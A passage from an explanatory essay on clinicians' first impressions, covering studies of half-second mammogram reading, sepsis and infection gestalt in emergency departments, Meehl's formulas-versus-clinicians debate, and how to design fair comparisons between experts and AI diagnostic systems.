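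Researchers often score these ratings with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"). Suppose a reader sees 100 abnormal and 100 normal mammograms, and we count any rating above 50 as a verdict of "abnormal". She gives that verdict on 69 of the abnormal images (her hit rate) and 31 of the normal ones (her false-alarm rate). Each rate converts to a z-score, which is the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve to its left, and d′ is the difference:

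d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate) = z(0.69) − z(0.31) = 0.50 − (−0.50) = 1.0

A more cautious reader might label only 50 of the abnormal images as abnormal, along with 16 of the normal ones. Her d′ is 0 − (−0.99), which is also about 1.0. She has a stricter threshold but can tell the images apart equally well. Someone who guesses has equal hit and false-alarm rates, so their d′ is 0. If the ratings follow bell curves of equal width, a d′ of 1 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.76.

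*A half-second glimpse often lets radiologists identify breast cancer cases* (Evans, Haygood and colleagues, 2016) reports that radiologists who see a mammogram for half a second reach a d′ of about 1. This measures how well they distinguish abnormal mammograms from normal ones, with 0 being chance. In the group's earlier work, people without medical training did no better than chance. Radiologists reach 2.5 to 3 with normal viewing, so nobody proposes screening women with half-second views.

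A longer look adds little unless the reader also searches the image. In *Comparable prediction of breast cancer risk from a glimpse*, Raat, Farr and colleagues (2021) told 11 radiologists to look for as long as they liked but to go with their gut feeling. The radiologists took about five and a half seconds per image. They had a somewhat higher d′ than 16 other radiologists who had only half a second, but their AUC was not reliably better. Psychology students performed at chance with or without a time limit.

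### Whether the radiologists know where to look

Evans's group also asked radiologists to click on an outline of the breast where they thought the abnormality was. Their clicks hit it no more often than chance. The researchers concluded that the signal is spread across the whole image, and that a radiologist can use it to detect an abnormality without knowing where it is. Kundel and Nodine had thought that the first impression guides the eyes to the suspicious spot. The dispute affects how an evaluator should score an AI system, because a benchmark that gives credit only for marking the right spot cannot measure the use of a cue that has no location.

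Carrigan, Wardle and Rich (2018) got a different result in *Finding cancer in mammograms*. They showed 12 very experienced readers 160 mammograms, half of which contained a single mass, for either a quarter of a second or a full second. When readers correctly reported a mass after a quarter of a second, they clicked inside it 35% of the time in mostly fatty breasts and 11% of the time in dense ones. Random clicks would have hit it 4.4% of the time.

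The choice of images probably explains part of the difference. Carrigan and colleagues used only discrete masses, while Evans's earlier experiment included architectural distortions, where the tissue is pulled out of shape without a distinct lump. Distortions are hard to locate exactly. Carrigan and colleagues also suggest that their readers were more experienced.

They also have statistical complaints. Failing to beat chance doesn't show that readers have no information about location. In the main condition of one 2016 experiment, 21% of clicks hit the lesion, but with only 14 readers Evans and colleagues could not distinguish that from chance. A reader may also click just outside a mass they saw. When Carrigan and colleagues accepted clicks within 27 millimetres of the edge, the success rate in dense breasts after a quarter of a second rose from 11% to 20%, against a chance level of 9.1%.

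Lucky guesses can also look like detection without location. If a reader sees the mass in 5 of 20 images and guesses "mass" in 30% of the other 15, four or five images will look like this although the reader detected nothing in them. In dense breasts, Carrigan and colleagues found no more such cases than guessing would produce. There were very few, so this is weak evidence against Evans's view, but it does show that her view needs a correction for guessing.

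Information about location may also affect what radiologists do without their reporting it. In *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, Carrigan, Curby and colleagues (2019) showed 26 radiologists chest X-rays for a fifth of a second each. The radiologists' only task was to press a key when a faint grey dot appeared afterwards, so the X-ray was irrelevant. They responded faster when the dot appeared on the same side as a lung nodule in the X-ray, and the effect reversed when the X-rays were upside down. This fits with the review *Eye Movements in Medical Image Perception*, which says that attention can reach a target before the eyes have moved. An evaluator can therefore use reaction times to detect an expert's response to a cue that a direct question might not reveal.

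So for distinct lumps, Carrigan's group has the stronger argument. But Evans and colleagues also tested images with no lesion to locate.

### Removing one cue at a time

If radiologists can't say which cues they are responding to, an experimenter can remove the possible cues one by one. Evans and colleagues did this in four experiments, each with 9 to 15 radiologists.

| What the radiologists saw for half a second | d′ |
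|---|---|
| Both breasts of the same woman, one abnormal | 1.14 |
| An abnormal breast beside another woman's normal breast | 0.66 |
| An abnormal breast alone | 1.16 |
| The opposite breast alone, with no visible lesion | 0.59 |
| Both breasts, unaltered (a separate experiment) | 1.06 |
| Both breasts, fine detail only | 0.97 |
| Both breasts, coarse shapes only | 0.26 |
| A small patch of tissue with no lesion in it | 0.33–0.40 |

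One candidate cue was asymmetry, since a difference between a woman's two breasts can be a sign of cancer. Radiologists did worse when shown paired images of breasts from different women, but they did as well with one breast as with a matching pair, so they do not need asymmetry. Filtering the images showed that nearly all of the signal is in the fine detail. This surprised the researchers because people usually get the gist of an ordinary scene from its coarse shapes.

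The last experiment showed radiologists a patch of about an eighth of a breast. When the patch contained no lesion, their performance was weak but still above chance, and it was no different for patches from the breast with cancer than for patches from the other breast. If the eight patches of a breast carried independent information, their combined d′ would be √8 times that of one patch, or about 0.9 to 1.1. That is close to the score for whole breasts, so a faint texture spread across the tissue could account for the radiologists' performance.

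Breast density is the obvious alternative explanation, because dense breasts are more likely to develop cancer. The radiologists' ratings were almost uncorrelated with other radiologists' density ratings of the same images. However, density alone would have produced scores about as good as the radiologists' in the mixed pairs and the opposite breasts, and Evans and colleagues concede that a larger experiment might find a connection. The patches are better evidence against this explanation, because their density ratings did not distinguish the groups.

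### Scans from before anyone could see the cancer

Brennan, Gandomkar and colleagues (2018), in *Radiologists can detect the 'gist' of breast cancer before any overt signs*, showed 23 radiologists and breast physicians 200 mammograms of single breasts for half a second each. The mammograms fell into five groups of 40. Two groups were earlier scans that clinics had reported as normal, from women who were diagnosed with cancer at a later screening. A sign of cancer was visible in hindsight in one of these groups, but in the other nobody could find a sign even when they knew about the diagnosis. The comparison group came from women who still had no cancer two years later.

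The median AUC was 0.81 for scans with a current cancer. It was about 0.65 both for earlier scans with a sign visible in hindsight and for the healthy-looking opposite breast, but only 0.555 for earlier scans with no visible sign. That last result is probably not due to chance, because 20 of the 23 readers scored above 0.5 and the result held when the researchers removed the two images with the highest ratings. But a reader with an AUC of 0.555 would rate the future patient above the healthy woman in only about 11 of every 20 pairs, so it would be hard to base a decision about any particular woman on that reader's rating.

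The result matters more for how evaluators label their cases. A benchmark that uses the clinic's report as its reference standard would count all of these earlier scans as normal and, as with Melissa, penalise an AI system for being right. Evaluators can avoid this by following the women for several years before deciding which scans are normal, as Brennan and colleagues did for their comparison group.

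Raat and colleagues ran into a different problem with such scans. In their set, the earlier scans of future patients happened to show tissue that was less dense than in the normal scans, which the researchers noticed only when they went back to the images. The students seem to have judged by density or complexity, and so rated the future patients as healthier than the healthy women. The radiologists still rated the future patients as more abnormal, though less clearly than in other studies. A benchmark can easily contain an accidental difference like this, and an AI system trained and tested on the same collection might exploit it. Giving the test to people with no training, as Raat and colleagues did, is an easy way to check.

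### Readers who disagree with themselves

A radiologist's first impression would be a poor standard for an AI system if it changed from one month to the next. Gandomkar, Siviengphanom and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability of radiologists' first impression when interpreting a screening mammogram*, had 39 readers rate the same 160 mammograms twice, with about seven weeks between rounds. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC, which is roughly the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the images:

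ICC = variance between images ÷ (variance between images + all other variance)

The rest of the variance comes from readers' habits and noise. The ICC would be 1 if all readers agreed on every image's rating, and about 0 if their ratings were unrelated to the image.

The ICC between readers was 0.31. A typical reader's agreement with their own earlier ratings was 0.52. Only 13 of the 39 readers reached 0.6, which the researchers treat as the minimum for research, and three exceeded 0.7. The readers who were best at detecting cancer were more consistent, but their median was still only 0.63.

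Yet the readers' accuracy hardly changed. Their average AUC for telling cancers from normal scans was 0.73 in the first round and 0.72 in the second. Readers seem to pick up the signal in one set of cancers the first time and in a partly different set the second time. When Gandomkar and colleagues averaged the ratings of all 39 readers for each image, the two rounds agreed almost perfectly, with an ICC of 0.96. Some of that agreement is due to the same people taking part twice, but it suggests that the images contain a stable signal that readers detect unreliably in a single glance.

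These figures limit what a score can mean on a benchmark built on experts' ratings. Two readers' ratings correlate at about 0.31, so an AI system that perfectly predicted the part of the ratings that readers share would correlate with one randomly chosen reader at only about 0.56, the square root of 0.31. Its developer could truthfully claim that the system agrees with radiologists better than they agree with each other, but this would not show whether it finds cancer.

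Averaging ratings across a panel makes them more reliable. With *k* readers, the reliability of the average is *k* × ICC ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × ICC). At an ICC of 0.31, five readers give 0.69, ten give 0.82 and twenty give 0.90. Most benchmarks with expert labels would struggle to pay for twenty radiologists per image, though the cost is lower than it sounds because each reading takes only half a second. Averaging removes only the errors that differ between readers. Raat's students shared the error of rating the wrong women as healthy, so a larger panel of them would have given a more reliable average without correcting that error.

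The benchmark should also treat high and low first-impression ratings differently. Gandomkar and colleagues examined the 20 images each reader rated highest in each round. On average, 11 were current cancers and 2 were normal, where a random draw would have given 5 of each. Among the 20 lowest-rated images, 5 were cancers and 4 were normal. A strong sense that something is wrong is therefore evidence of cancer, but the lack of one is almost no evidence that an image is normal, so nobody should use low ratings to label images as normal.

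The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index is meant to identify experts from judges' ratings alone when there is no reference standard. It divides discrimination (how differently a judge rates different cases) by inconsistency (how differently the judge rates the same case on different occasions). Both measures are needed because a judge who rates every case 50 is perfectly consistent, and one who rates at random appears to discriminate.

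Suppose two readers each rate three mammograms twice. The first gives 20 and 30, then 50 and 60, then 80 and 90. The second gives 10 and 40, then 40 and 70, then 70 and 100. Both have average ratings of 25, 55 and 85, so both have a discrimination of 900, the variance of those averages. The variance between repeated ratings is 50 for the first reader and 450 for the second, so their indices are 18 and 2.

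The index's weakness is that a judge can be consistent about something irrelevant. Larrick and Feiler give the example of an astrologer who reasons consistently from the stars to people's behaviour without ever predicting it. There is also some evidence that the index can fail to pick out experienced people. In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in weather scenarios. The three groups' scores did not differ significantly in the first of the two studies. The pilots may have been no better at the task, but the index can't be used to check this.

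The index needs adapting before it can be used on AI. Many image models always give the same output for the same file, so their inconsistency is zero and the index is infinite. An evaluator would have to measure how much the output varies under changes that shouldn't matter, such as a second exposure of the same breast or a slightly different crop.

### Running the same tests on an AI system

An evaluator can repeat Evans's experiments with an AI system in place of the radiologists. The evaluator takes a set of images with known outcomes and makes a second version of each with one cue blurred, removed or swapped. A panel of experts and the system rate both versions, and the evaluator checks whether their ratings change together.

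For example, the radiologists' d′ fell from 1.06 to 0.26 when blurring removed the fine detail. If an AI system's d′ fell only from 1.5 to 1.4 on the same images, it would be getting most of its information from something other than the texture that the radiologists used. That may be fine if the other information is real, but it could also be an accident of the collection, like the density of Raat's scans. If the system's d′ also fell sharply, it might have learned the radiologists' cue or depended on something else that blurring removes. The evaluator can learn more by checking whether the images whose ratings drop most for the panel are also those whose ratings drop most for the system. This requires a panel because one reader's rating can change a good deal between viewings of an identical image.

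An AI system may also do badly on an altered image because it never saw one like it in training. A control edit can help separate the two explanations. For instance, an evaluator who cuts out the lesion should also cut a piece of the same size from elsewhere in the image and check that the system's rating barely changes.

Evaluators can also remove a cue by accident. Many image models shrink their input, and shrinking a mammogram removes fine detail, much as the filter did that left Evans's radiologists with coarse shapes. Raat's radiologists still performed above chance with images of 800 by 1,000 pixels, so the signal survives some reduction. A general-purpose model that shrinks the image to a few hundred pixels across may lose that signal, so a test specification should state the resolution after shrinking as well as the resolution of the file.

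A computer can probably detect the gist signal. *Computer-extracted global radiomic features can predict the radiologists' first impression* (2023) found that measurements a program takes across the whole image can predict how radiologists will rate it at a glance. People can also learn the signal without anyone describing it. In *Using global feedback to induce learning of gist of abnormality in mammograms*, Raat, Kyle-Davidson and Evans (2023) gave 15 untrained people nine practice sessions in which they were told only each mammogram's category, and 12 improved. *Multiple expressions of "expert" abnormality gist in novices following perceptual learning* (2023) reports that 20 novices performed above chance after brief training with microscope images of tissue. Labelled examples may also be enough for an image model to learn the signal.

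A given mammography system may or may not have learned the signal. *Global processing provides malignancy evidence complementary to the information captured by humans* (2021) concluded that the half-second impression contains evidence of cancer that both radiologists and a machine miss when they inspect the image in detail. In one of its experiments, 19 radiologists rated 60 cases twice, once after a brief glimpse and once in the usual way. Gandomkar and colleagues add that the readers who do best at a glimpse are not necessarily the best in ordinary reading, and that radiologists may overrule their first impression once they look closely. An evaluator can repeat the comparison with any newer system by checking whether its score predicts cancer better when combined with a panel's average first impression. If it does, the system is missing something that the panel saw.

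### An early attempt with faces

*Deep Learning for Identification of Acute Illness and Facial Cues of Illness* (Castela Forte, Voinea and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to recognise acute illness from photographs of faces, a task closer to Darlene's glance. Photographs of acutely ill patients are hard to obtain, so the researchers used make-up to give 26 healthy volunteers seven signs of illness, including pale lips, sunken eyes and a drooping mouth. They used software to transfer these signs to 164 other faces. They trained separate models on the mouth, nose, skin and eyes, and a fifth that combined all four.

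The test photographs showed 19 volunteers before and after an injection of a bacterial toxin that briefly makes people feel ill. The combined model had an AUC of 0.67. It classified all 19 photographs of ill people as ill, but also 11 of the 19 photographs of the same people when healthy. The mouth model alone did just as well (0.68), while the skin model was no better than guessing (0.51).

Despite this result, skin may still be informative, and Darlene may have been right to notice it. The make-up could reproduce only signs that the medical literature had already described, so the training photographs contained no deliberate example of a cue that experts cannot name. The volunteers had also been ill for only two hours, and the models received the photographs at 128 by 128 pixels, which may be too coarse to show mottling.

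The study also can't show how the models compare with experts, because no clinicians rated the same photographs. Its nearest comparison was an earlier study in which people without medical training had an AUC of 0.62. A cue-removal test would need experienced nurses to rate the photographs too, first in colour and then in black and white. If the nurses' accuracy dropped without colour and the model's did not, the nurses would be using a colour cue in the photographs that the model had failed to learn. The evaluator could also put the mouth from a person's ill photograph onto their healthy one.

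## Bedside studies: clinicians' first impressions against scores and models

Researchers in hospitals can run the comparison with experts that the study of ill faces lacked. They ask a clinician for a judgment within minutes of meeting a patient, calculate a score or run a model on whatever the hospital has recorded by then, and wait to find out what was wrong. The clinician can respond to anything in the room, including cues that nobody will write down. A clinician who does better than the model may have had better information, or may have made better use of the same information. Evidence on the second possibility goes back to the 1920s, and most of it favours formulas.

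### Formulas against clinicians

The American psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for formulas in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He separated the facts about a person from the method of combining them, which could be a clinician's judgment or a fixed rule, such as a formula, a table or a computer program. Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods, and the fixed rule did at least as well in every one.

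Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, describe an early study, from 1943, in which counsellors predicted the grades of new college students. The counsellors had each student's aptitude score and school record, several other tests, an eight-page form about hobbies and home life, and an interview. An equation that used only the aptitude score and school record did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. The counsellors presumably noticed a good deal in the interviews, but it didn't make their predictions any better than the equation's.

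The 136 studies that Kahneman and Klein cite, in which humans did better in only 8, come from a later review by Grove, Zald and colleagues, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000). It found that mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. The review included a study only if the clinician and the formula had the same information, or if one had all of the other's information and more. The formula never had more than the clinician, and in most of the studies it had less. Many clinicians therefore had information that the formula lacked and still did not predict more accurately. Grove and Meehl found no common feature, such as a field or a type of clinician, among the eight exceptions. They attributed them to chance and the clinicians' extra information.

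This is a good reason to doubt clinicians who say they can see more than the chart shows. It is weaker evidence about a nurse like Darlene, because many of the studies were about outcomes such as parole violations or job success, which probably have fewer regular cues than an infection does.

Meehl also did not object to using impressions as inputs to a formula. In a 1941 study, Wittman added up 30 ratings with fixed weights to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Some ratings were as vague as whether the patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. The total was right for 90% of the patients who went into remission and 85% of those who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff's forecasts were right for 52% and 49%. A neonatal ward could let Darlene record that an infant looks funny and use a formula to weight that impression.

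### The broken leg

Meehl allowed one exception. Suppose a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday, but a researcher learns that he broke his thigh bone a few days ago and is in a hip cast. The researcher should obviously ignore the formula. Darlene's glance at Melissa looks like another broken-leg case, since she saw something important that wasn't in the chart.

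Clinicians often use this argument to justify overruling a formula, and Grove and Meehl answer it with arithmetic. Suppose a clinician and a formula each predict yes or no for 1,000 patients and disagree about 200 of them. Exactly one of the two is right about each of those 200. If the clinician is right about 87 and the formula about 113, the formula is right about 26 more patients overall, because they make the same predictions for the other 800. So when clinicians are less accurate overall in these comparisons, they must be wrong more often than right when they disagree with the formula.

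But the 200 disagreements may be a mixture. Perhaps the clinician saw a broken leg in 30 of them and was right 27 times. In the other 170, the clinician weighed the same facts differently from the formula, or inconsistently, and was right only 60 times. A hospital that always followed the formula would judge 113 of the 200 patients correctly. If it followed the clinician only for the broken legs, it would judge 137 correctly.

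Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had separated the two kinds of disagreement. They suggested that if research bore this out, clinicians should overrule a formula only for something clear-cut. A hip cast is clear-cut because anyone can see it and everyone knows what it prevents. An olive tinge in the skin is harder to see and its meaning is less certain, so only a count of how such cases turn out can show whether nurses should overrule a formula because of it. An evaluator could get that count by having clinicians mark, at the time, every case in which they think they have noticed something the AI system has no access to, and scoring those cases separately.

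### Judging sepsis within 15 minutes

*Early Physician Gestalt Versus Usual Screening Tools for the Prediction of Sepsis* (Knack, Scott and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians with formulas in the emergency department of a Minneapolis hospital. It covered critically ill adults sent straight to a four-bed resuscitation area, excluding those with an obvious cause such as an injury, a stroke or a heart attack. Within 15 minutes of the patient's arrival, an observer asked the physician to rate the likelihood of sepsis from 0 to 100, and asked again at about an hour. The study included 2,484 encounters and 59 physicians, and 275 patients (11%) had sepsis among their discharge diagnoses.

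For comparison, the researchers calculated four standard scores, which add up points for abnormal vital signs and, for SIRS and SOFA, blood results. They also built a logistic regression, a simple model that weights measurements and adds them up, and used a method called LASSO to drop the less useful ones. In a critique of the study, *Gestalt is better than decision tools for identifying sepsis*, the physician Morgenstern (2024) lists how many patients had enough data for each score.

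| Method at 15 minutes | AUC | Patients with enough data |
|---|---|---|
| Physician's rating | 0.90 | |
| Regression model | 0.84 | |
| qSOFA | 0.67 | 100% |
| SIRS | 0.67 | 7% |
| SOFA | 0.67 | 2% |
| MEWS | 0.66 | 59% |

The physicians' median rating was 81 for patients with sepsis and 8 for the others, and the results at one hour were similar.

Hardly any patients had the data for SIRS or SOFA within the first 15 minutes, so the study shows how useful those scores are to a physician who has to act in that time, not how well they work when complete. Missing data can't fully explain the scores' poor performance, because every patient had enough data for qSOFA and it did no better. Morgenstern adds that none of these scores really diagnoses sepsis. The definition also requires an infection, and a clinician has to judge whether there is one.

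The gap between the physicians and the regression model matters more for testing AI. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the data, about 2,000 encounters with some 220 cases of sepsis, and tested it on the rest. A model trained on more data, or one that could use paramedics' and nurses' notes, might have matched the physicians. But the physicians may also have been responding to how the patients looked and spoke, in which case no model with the same inputs could fully match them. Comparing two AUCs cannot show which explanation is right, but a statistical test called ExpertTest is designed to do so.

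Asking the physicians about sepsis may also have given them an advantage over a formula. As Morgenstern points out, a physician who has left the room thinking of a blood clot in the lung may consider sepsis only when an observer brings it up.

Pandey, Knack and colleagues (2025), in *Factors and outcomes associated with under- and overdiagnosis of sepsis*, examined how the ratings would translate into decisions. If a rating of 50 or more counts as a diagnosis, the physicians caught 227 of the 275 patients with sepsis and wrongly suspected it in 333 others, for a sensitivity of 83% and a specificity of 85%. With a cut-off of 10, sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity drops to 52%. The physicians seem to have acted on a threshold well below 50, because 88% of the patients with sepsis whom they had first rated below 50 still got antibiotics within three hours. An evaluator comparing an AI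 system's alarms with what clinicians would do therefore has to ask the clinicians both how likely they think the disease is and whether they would treat the patient.

The physicians first rated 48 of the patients with sepsis below 50. An hour after the patients arrived, when most of their blood results were back, the physicians rated 25 of those 48 at 50 or more. An evaluator who gives a model the first hour's results should therefore compare the model with the physicians' second rating.

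### When suspicion shapes the diagnosis

A more serious problem is that the physicians may have influenced the standard that Knack and colleagues used to score them. A physician who suspects sepsis orders cultures, starts antibiotics and writes "sepsis" in the notes, which the hospital uses to assign diagnosis codes when the patient leaves, while a physician who thinks of heart failure does none of this. Pandey and colleagues found that a patient's chance of getting antibiotics within three hours rose almost linearly with the physician's rating. They also cite an earlier paper, with two of the same authors, which found that most emergency patients who meet the criteria for sepsis leave hospital without the diagnosis. A physician's suspicion could therefore have a large effect on which patients get it.

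Researchers call this incorporation bias, meaning that the judgment being tested is part of the standard it is tested against. Unlike selective labels, it can occur even when every patient has a recorded outcome, because some of those outcomes will still be biased towards the expert's view.

If a physician's opinion influences even a few final diagnoses, it can determine whether the physician or a model scores better. Suppose 40 of 200 patients really have sepsis. A physician suspects sepsis in 30 of them and in 24 of the other 160. A model has the same sensitivity and specificity, but its mistakes are unrelated to the physician's. The physician's opinion then settles a few doubtful cases. Five of the ten septic patients whom the physician did not suspect are discharged with a diagnosis of pneumonia alone, and eight of the 24 whom the physician wrongly suspected are diagnosed with sepsis.

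| | Physician | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, by true state | 75% | 75% |
| Sensitivity, by recorded diagnosis | 88% | 64% |
| Specificity, by true state | 85% | 85% |
| Specificity, by recorded diagnosis | 90% | 83% |

The physician and the model are equally good, but 13 wrong diagnoses make the physician look much better.

Nobody knows how large the effect was in Minneapolis. Pandey and colleagues repeated their analysis with a different standard, counting any patient with codes for both infection and organ failure, whether or not anyone had written "sepsis". The ratings were only modestly less accurate against this standard. This is somewhat reassuring, but the infection codes also come from physicians' notes.

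Morgenstern thinks using the discharge diagnosis made the physicians look worse than they were. Some patients probably caught an infection later in their stay, and the study then counted the physician's low rating as a miss. But according to Pandey and colleagues, Knack's team accepted a sepsis code only if the hospital had marked the sepsis as present on arrival, which weakens the objection. Someone still had to decide that afterwards, so a few such cases may have been included.

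The same problem arose early in the debate about formulas, in Wittman's study of electroshock therapy, where the staff who had made the forecasts also judged, at a staff meeting, how well each patient had done. Grove and Meehl infer that this inflated the psychiatrists' score. The formula still predicted better than the psychiatrists, so the bias does not threaten that study's conclusion. It might threaten the conclusion of the Minneapolis study, because there the physicians predicted better.

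### A panel that could not see the ratings

A hospital can reduce this bias by having people who don't know the clinician's judgment decide what was wrong with each patient. Espejo, Nieves-Ortega and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Gestalt to Predict Bacterial Infection and Mortality in Emergency Department Patients*, did this for 444 adults with signs of infection and abnormal vital signs at the University Hospital in Basel. After a first look at the patient, and before any blood results or scans, the attending physician marked the probability of a bacterial infection on a scale from 0 to 10. Physicians need to tell bacterial infections from viral ones because antibiotics don't work against viruses.

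In 201 cases, a laboratory test had found a microbe that fitted the patient's illness, and the study team accepted that result as the answer. For the remaining cases, three specialists reviewed the charts without seeing the physician's rating or knowing the research question, and a fourth decided when they disagreed. The three agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.66.

The physicians' ratings had an AUC of 0.87 for bacterial infection, adjusted for age and sex. The best blood marker, C-reactive protein, reached 0.76, and NEWS, an early warning score based on vital signs, reached 0.65. The results were similar when Espejo and colleagues left out the cases on which the panel had disagreed. So physicians still do well when the standard does not come directly from their own diagnosis, although a blood marker is much easier to beat than a good model would be.

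The blinding was also incomplete. The panel could not see the rating, but it read follow-up letters, which probably mentioned what the hospital's doctors had thought and done. A laboratory test could be positive only if someone had ordered it. The specialists may also have shared the attending physicians' ideas about what a bacterial infection looks like.

The same physicians did less well when asked whether the patient had a more than 50% chance of dying within 30 days. Among patients for whom they gave an answer, they said yes for 16 of the 28 who died, a sensitivity of 57%, with a specificity of 83%. The low sensitivity isn't necessarily their fault, because probably few of these patients had a more than 50% chance of dying, and even a perfect forecaster would have said no for many who later died. But the physicians said yes too often, since only about one in five of the 82 patients for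 whom they said yes died.

The AUC can hide this. For a yes-or-no answer, it is the average of sensitivity and specificity, which here is 0.70. Espejo and colleagues report 0.84 after adjusting for age and sex, but much of the increase is presumably because older patients are more likely to die. With the same adjustment, NEWS, a score based on vital signs, reached 0.83, so the physicians' opinion predicted death about as well as NEWS did.

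This looks like Kahneman and Klein's fractionated expertise. An emergency physician often learns within a day or two whether a patient had a bacterial infection, but may never learn that the patient died three weeks later on another ward. The two results aren't fully comparable, because the physicians had a scale for one question and only yes or no for the other, and with so few deaths, the true sensitivity of their forecasts of death could be anywhere from 37% to 76%. Still, a developer should not assume from the infection result that the same physicians' forecasts of death would make a good standard for an AI system.

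### When the model did better than nurses

In New York, a model predicted hospital admissions better than triage nurses did. Mount Sinai's *AI Could Help Emergency Rooms Predict Admissions, Driving More Timely, Effective Care* presents the model, which could help hospitals learn hours sooner which emergency patients will need a bed. In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested it at six Mount Sinai hospitals over two months in 2024. Across 46,912 visits, 574 nurses recorded whether they expected the patient to be admitted as they finished triage, the first assessment of how urgently a patient needs care.

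The model averaged the outputs of two programs. One used decision trees on the patient's age, vital signs, past diagnoses, earlier visits and similar data. The other was a small language model that processed the triage notes. The researchers developed both with records from about 1.8 million visits, many hundreds of times the number Knack's team had.

The nurses identified 64.8% of the patients whom the hospitals went on to admit, with a specificity of 85.7%. With its threshold at 0.30, the model identified 70.8%, with a specificity of 88.9%. At the nurses' specificity, the model would have identified about 75%, judging by its results at neighbouring thresholds. Accuracy, which Nover and colleagues emphasise, is a poor measure here because the hospitals admitted only about a fifth of the patients. The nurses' accuracy was 81.6% and the model's was 85.4%, but a nurse who predicted that no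 patient would be admitted would have been right 80.6% of the time.

Nover and colleagues also tested whether the nurses could improve the model. They combined the two by predicting admission only when the nurse predicted it and the model put its chance above 50%. The combination was right 86.2% of the time and the model alone 86.7%, so they concluded that the nurses added nothing.

This test doesn't support that conclusion. With only two votes, a majority requires both, so a nurse could cancel an admission that the model had predicted but could never add one that it had missed. At a threshold of 50%, the model missed 4,986 of the 9,123 admissions, and the result would have been the same even if the nurse had recognised all 4,986. A better test would take patients to whom the model gives the same chance of admission and check whether the hospital admits more of those the nurse expected to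 be admitted.

The yes-or-no answers also didn't record how sure the nurses were. Nover and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Cameron and colleagues in which a simple score predicted admission better than nurses did overall, but nurses did better than the score when they felt confident. Cameron's team suggested using the score and letting nurses overrule it when they are certain, which is close to what Grove and Meehl had in mind. Kahneman and Klein's warning about confidence still applies, so a hospital would need to check that its own nurses are right more often when they feel sure.

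The model's inputs also included the nurses' judgment, through the triage notes and the Emergency Severity Index, a five-level rating of urgency that the nurse assigns. This rating was one of the model's three strongest single predictors, and according to *Does Provider Identity at Triage Improve Machine Learning Prediction of Hospital Admission?* (2026), it rests partly on the nurse's clinical judgment. If a nurse thought a patient looked worse than the numbers indicated and rated the case as more urgent, the model received that impression through the rating. The result is good evidence that a model can combine a nurse's observations with a patient's history better than a busy nurse does, as Meehl would have expected. But it can't show how well the model would do without the nurse.

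Admission is also a decision by the hospital, so a nurse who rightly sensed that a patient was seriously ill would count as wrong if a physician sent the patient home. The physicians may also have seen the nurse's urgency rating before they decided, which would favour both the nurses and the model.

### Designing a fairer comparison

A hospital that wanted to compare a sepsis system with nurses like Darlene could ask every nurse, at fixed times in each shift, how likely each infant in her care is to have an infection, from 0 to 100. If nurses gave a rating only when they were worried, the hospital would have no ratings for the infants who did not worry them. The system would make its own estimate from the records available at that minute. Nobody who treats the infants would see either number. A worried nurse would still call the physician, and the hospital would log the call.

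The hospital would follow every infant for several days, including those who had not been tested. A panel would then decide which infants had been infected, using charts with the nurses' comments, the reasons for ordering tests and the doctors' working diagnoses removed. The panel would still see that a test had been done. The evaluator could check how much this matters by repeating the analysis with only the clearest cases, as Espejo and colleagues did.

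A second group of nurses, who see only the chart, would help to explain any difference. Suppose the nurses at the bedside reach an AUC of 0.90, the nurses with only the chart 0.80, and the system 0.84. The system then uses the chart better than the nurses do, but its advantage of 0.04 is smaller than the 0.10 that nurses gain from seeing the infant. The developer would probably gain more from adding a camera, or a field for the nurse's rating, than from improving the algorithm. If the nurses with only the chart also reached 0.90, the information would already be in the records, and the developer would need a better model.

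The comparison should use the strongest model the hospital can obtain. The regression in Minneapolis was fitted to about 2,000 encounters, and the language model in New York was of a type that dates from 2018. Neither result is a good guide to how a current multimodal model would perform, since it can take in the notes, a photograph and a recording of the patient's voice. Espejo and colleagues suggest combining a physician's impression with vital signs and assessments of speech and gait. As an AI system receives more of these inputs, the clinician has fewer cues that the system lacks, and an evaluator would have to repeat the comparison.

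The study would also have to be large. Knack's team planned for about 2,500 encounters to get roughly 250 cases of sepsis. On a ward where 4% of infants have an infection, getting the same number of cases would take more than 6,000 infants. Even 250 cases may be too few to judge individual nurses. The 59 physicians in Minneapolis each saw fewer than five patients with sepsis on average, so some could have been excellent and others little better than the scores, even though the group's AUC was 0.90.

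## Statistical tests: whether experts know something the data lack

The physicians in Minneapolis may have recognised sepsis better than a regression model because they had information that it lacked. Past records can help test this kind of explanation. If Darlene sees things that the chart lacks, then among infants with similar charts, those who worry her should be infected more often than those who don't. A hospital can test this without asking her what she noticed.

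An expert can be less accurate than a model and still have information that the model lacks, so comparing their accuracy would not test whether the expert has such information.

### Splitting a judge's accuracy into parts

The psychologist Egon Brunswik compared judgment to looking at the world through a lens made of cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* illustrates this with a study by Einhorn, in which physicians examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. Einhorn compared their judgments with how many months the patients lived. To analyse judgments like these, a researcher lists the cues and fits two linear formulas, as *Brunswik's fundamental principle explained* sets out. One formula predicts the outcome from the listed cues, and the other predicts the physician's judgment from the same cues. The lens model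 equation then splits the physician's achievement, which is the correlation between judgments and outcomes, into parts:

achievement = G × Rs × Re + C × √(1 − Rs²) × √(1 − Re²)

| Term | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Re | How well the listed cues predict the outcome | 0.7 |
| Rs | How well the listed cues predict the physician's judgments | 0.8 |
| G | How closely the two formulas' predictions agree | 0.9 |
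| C | Whether the two formulas' errors go together | 0 or 0.3 |

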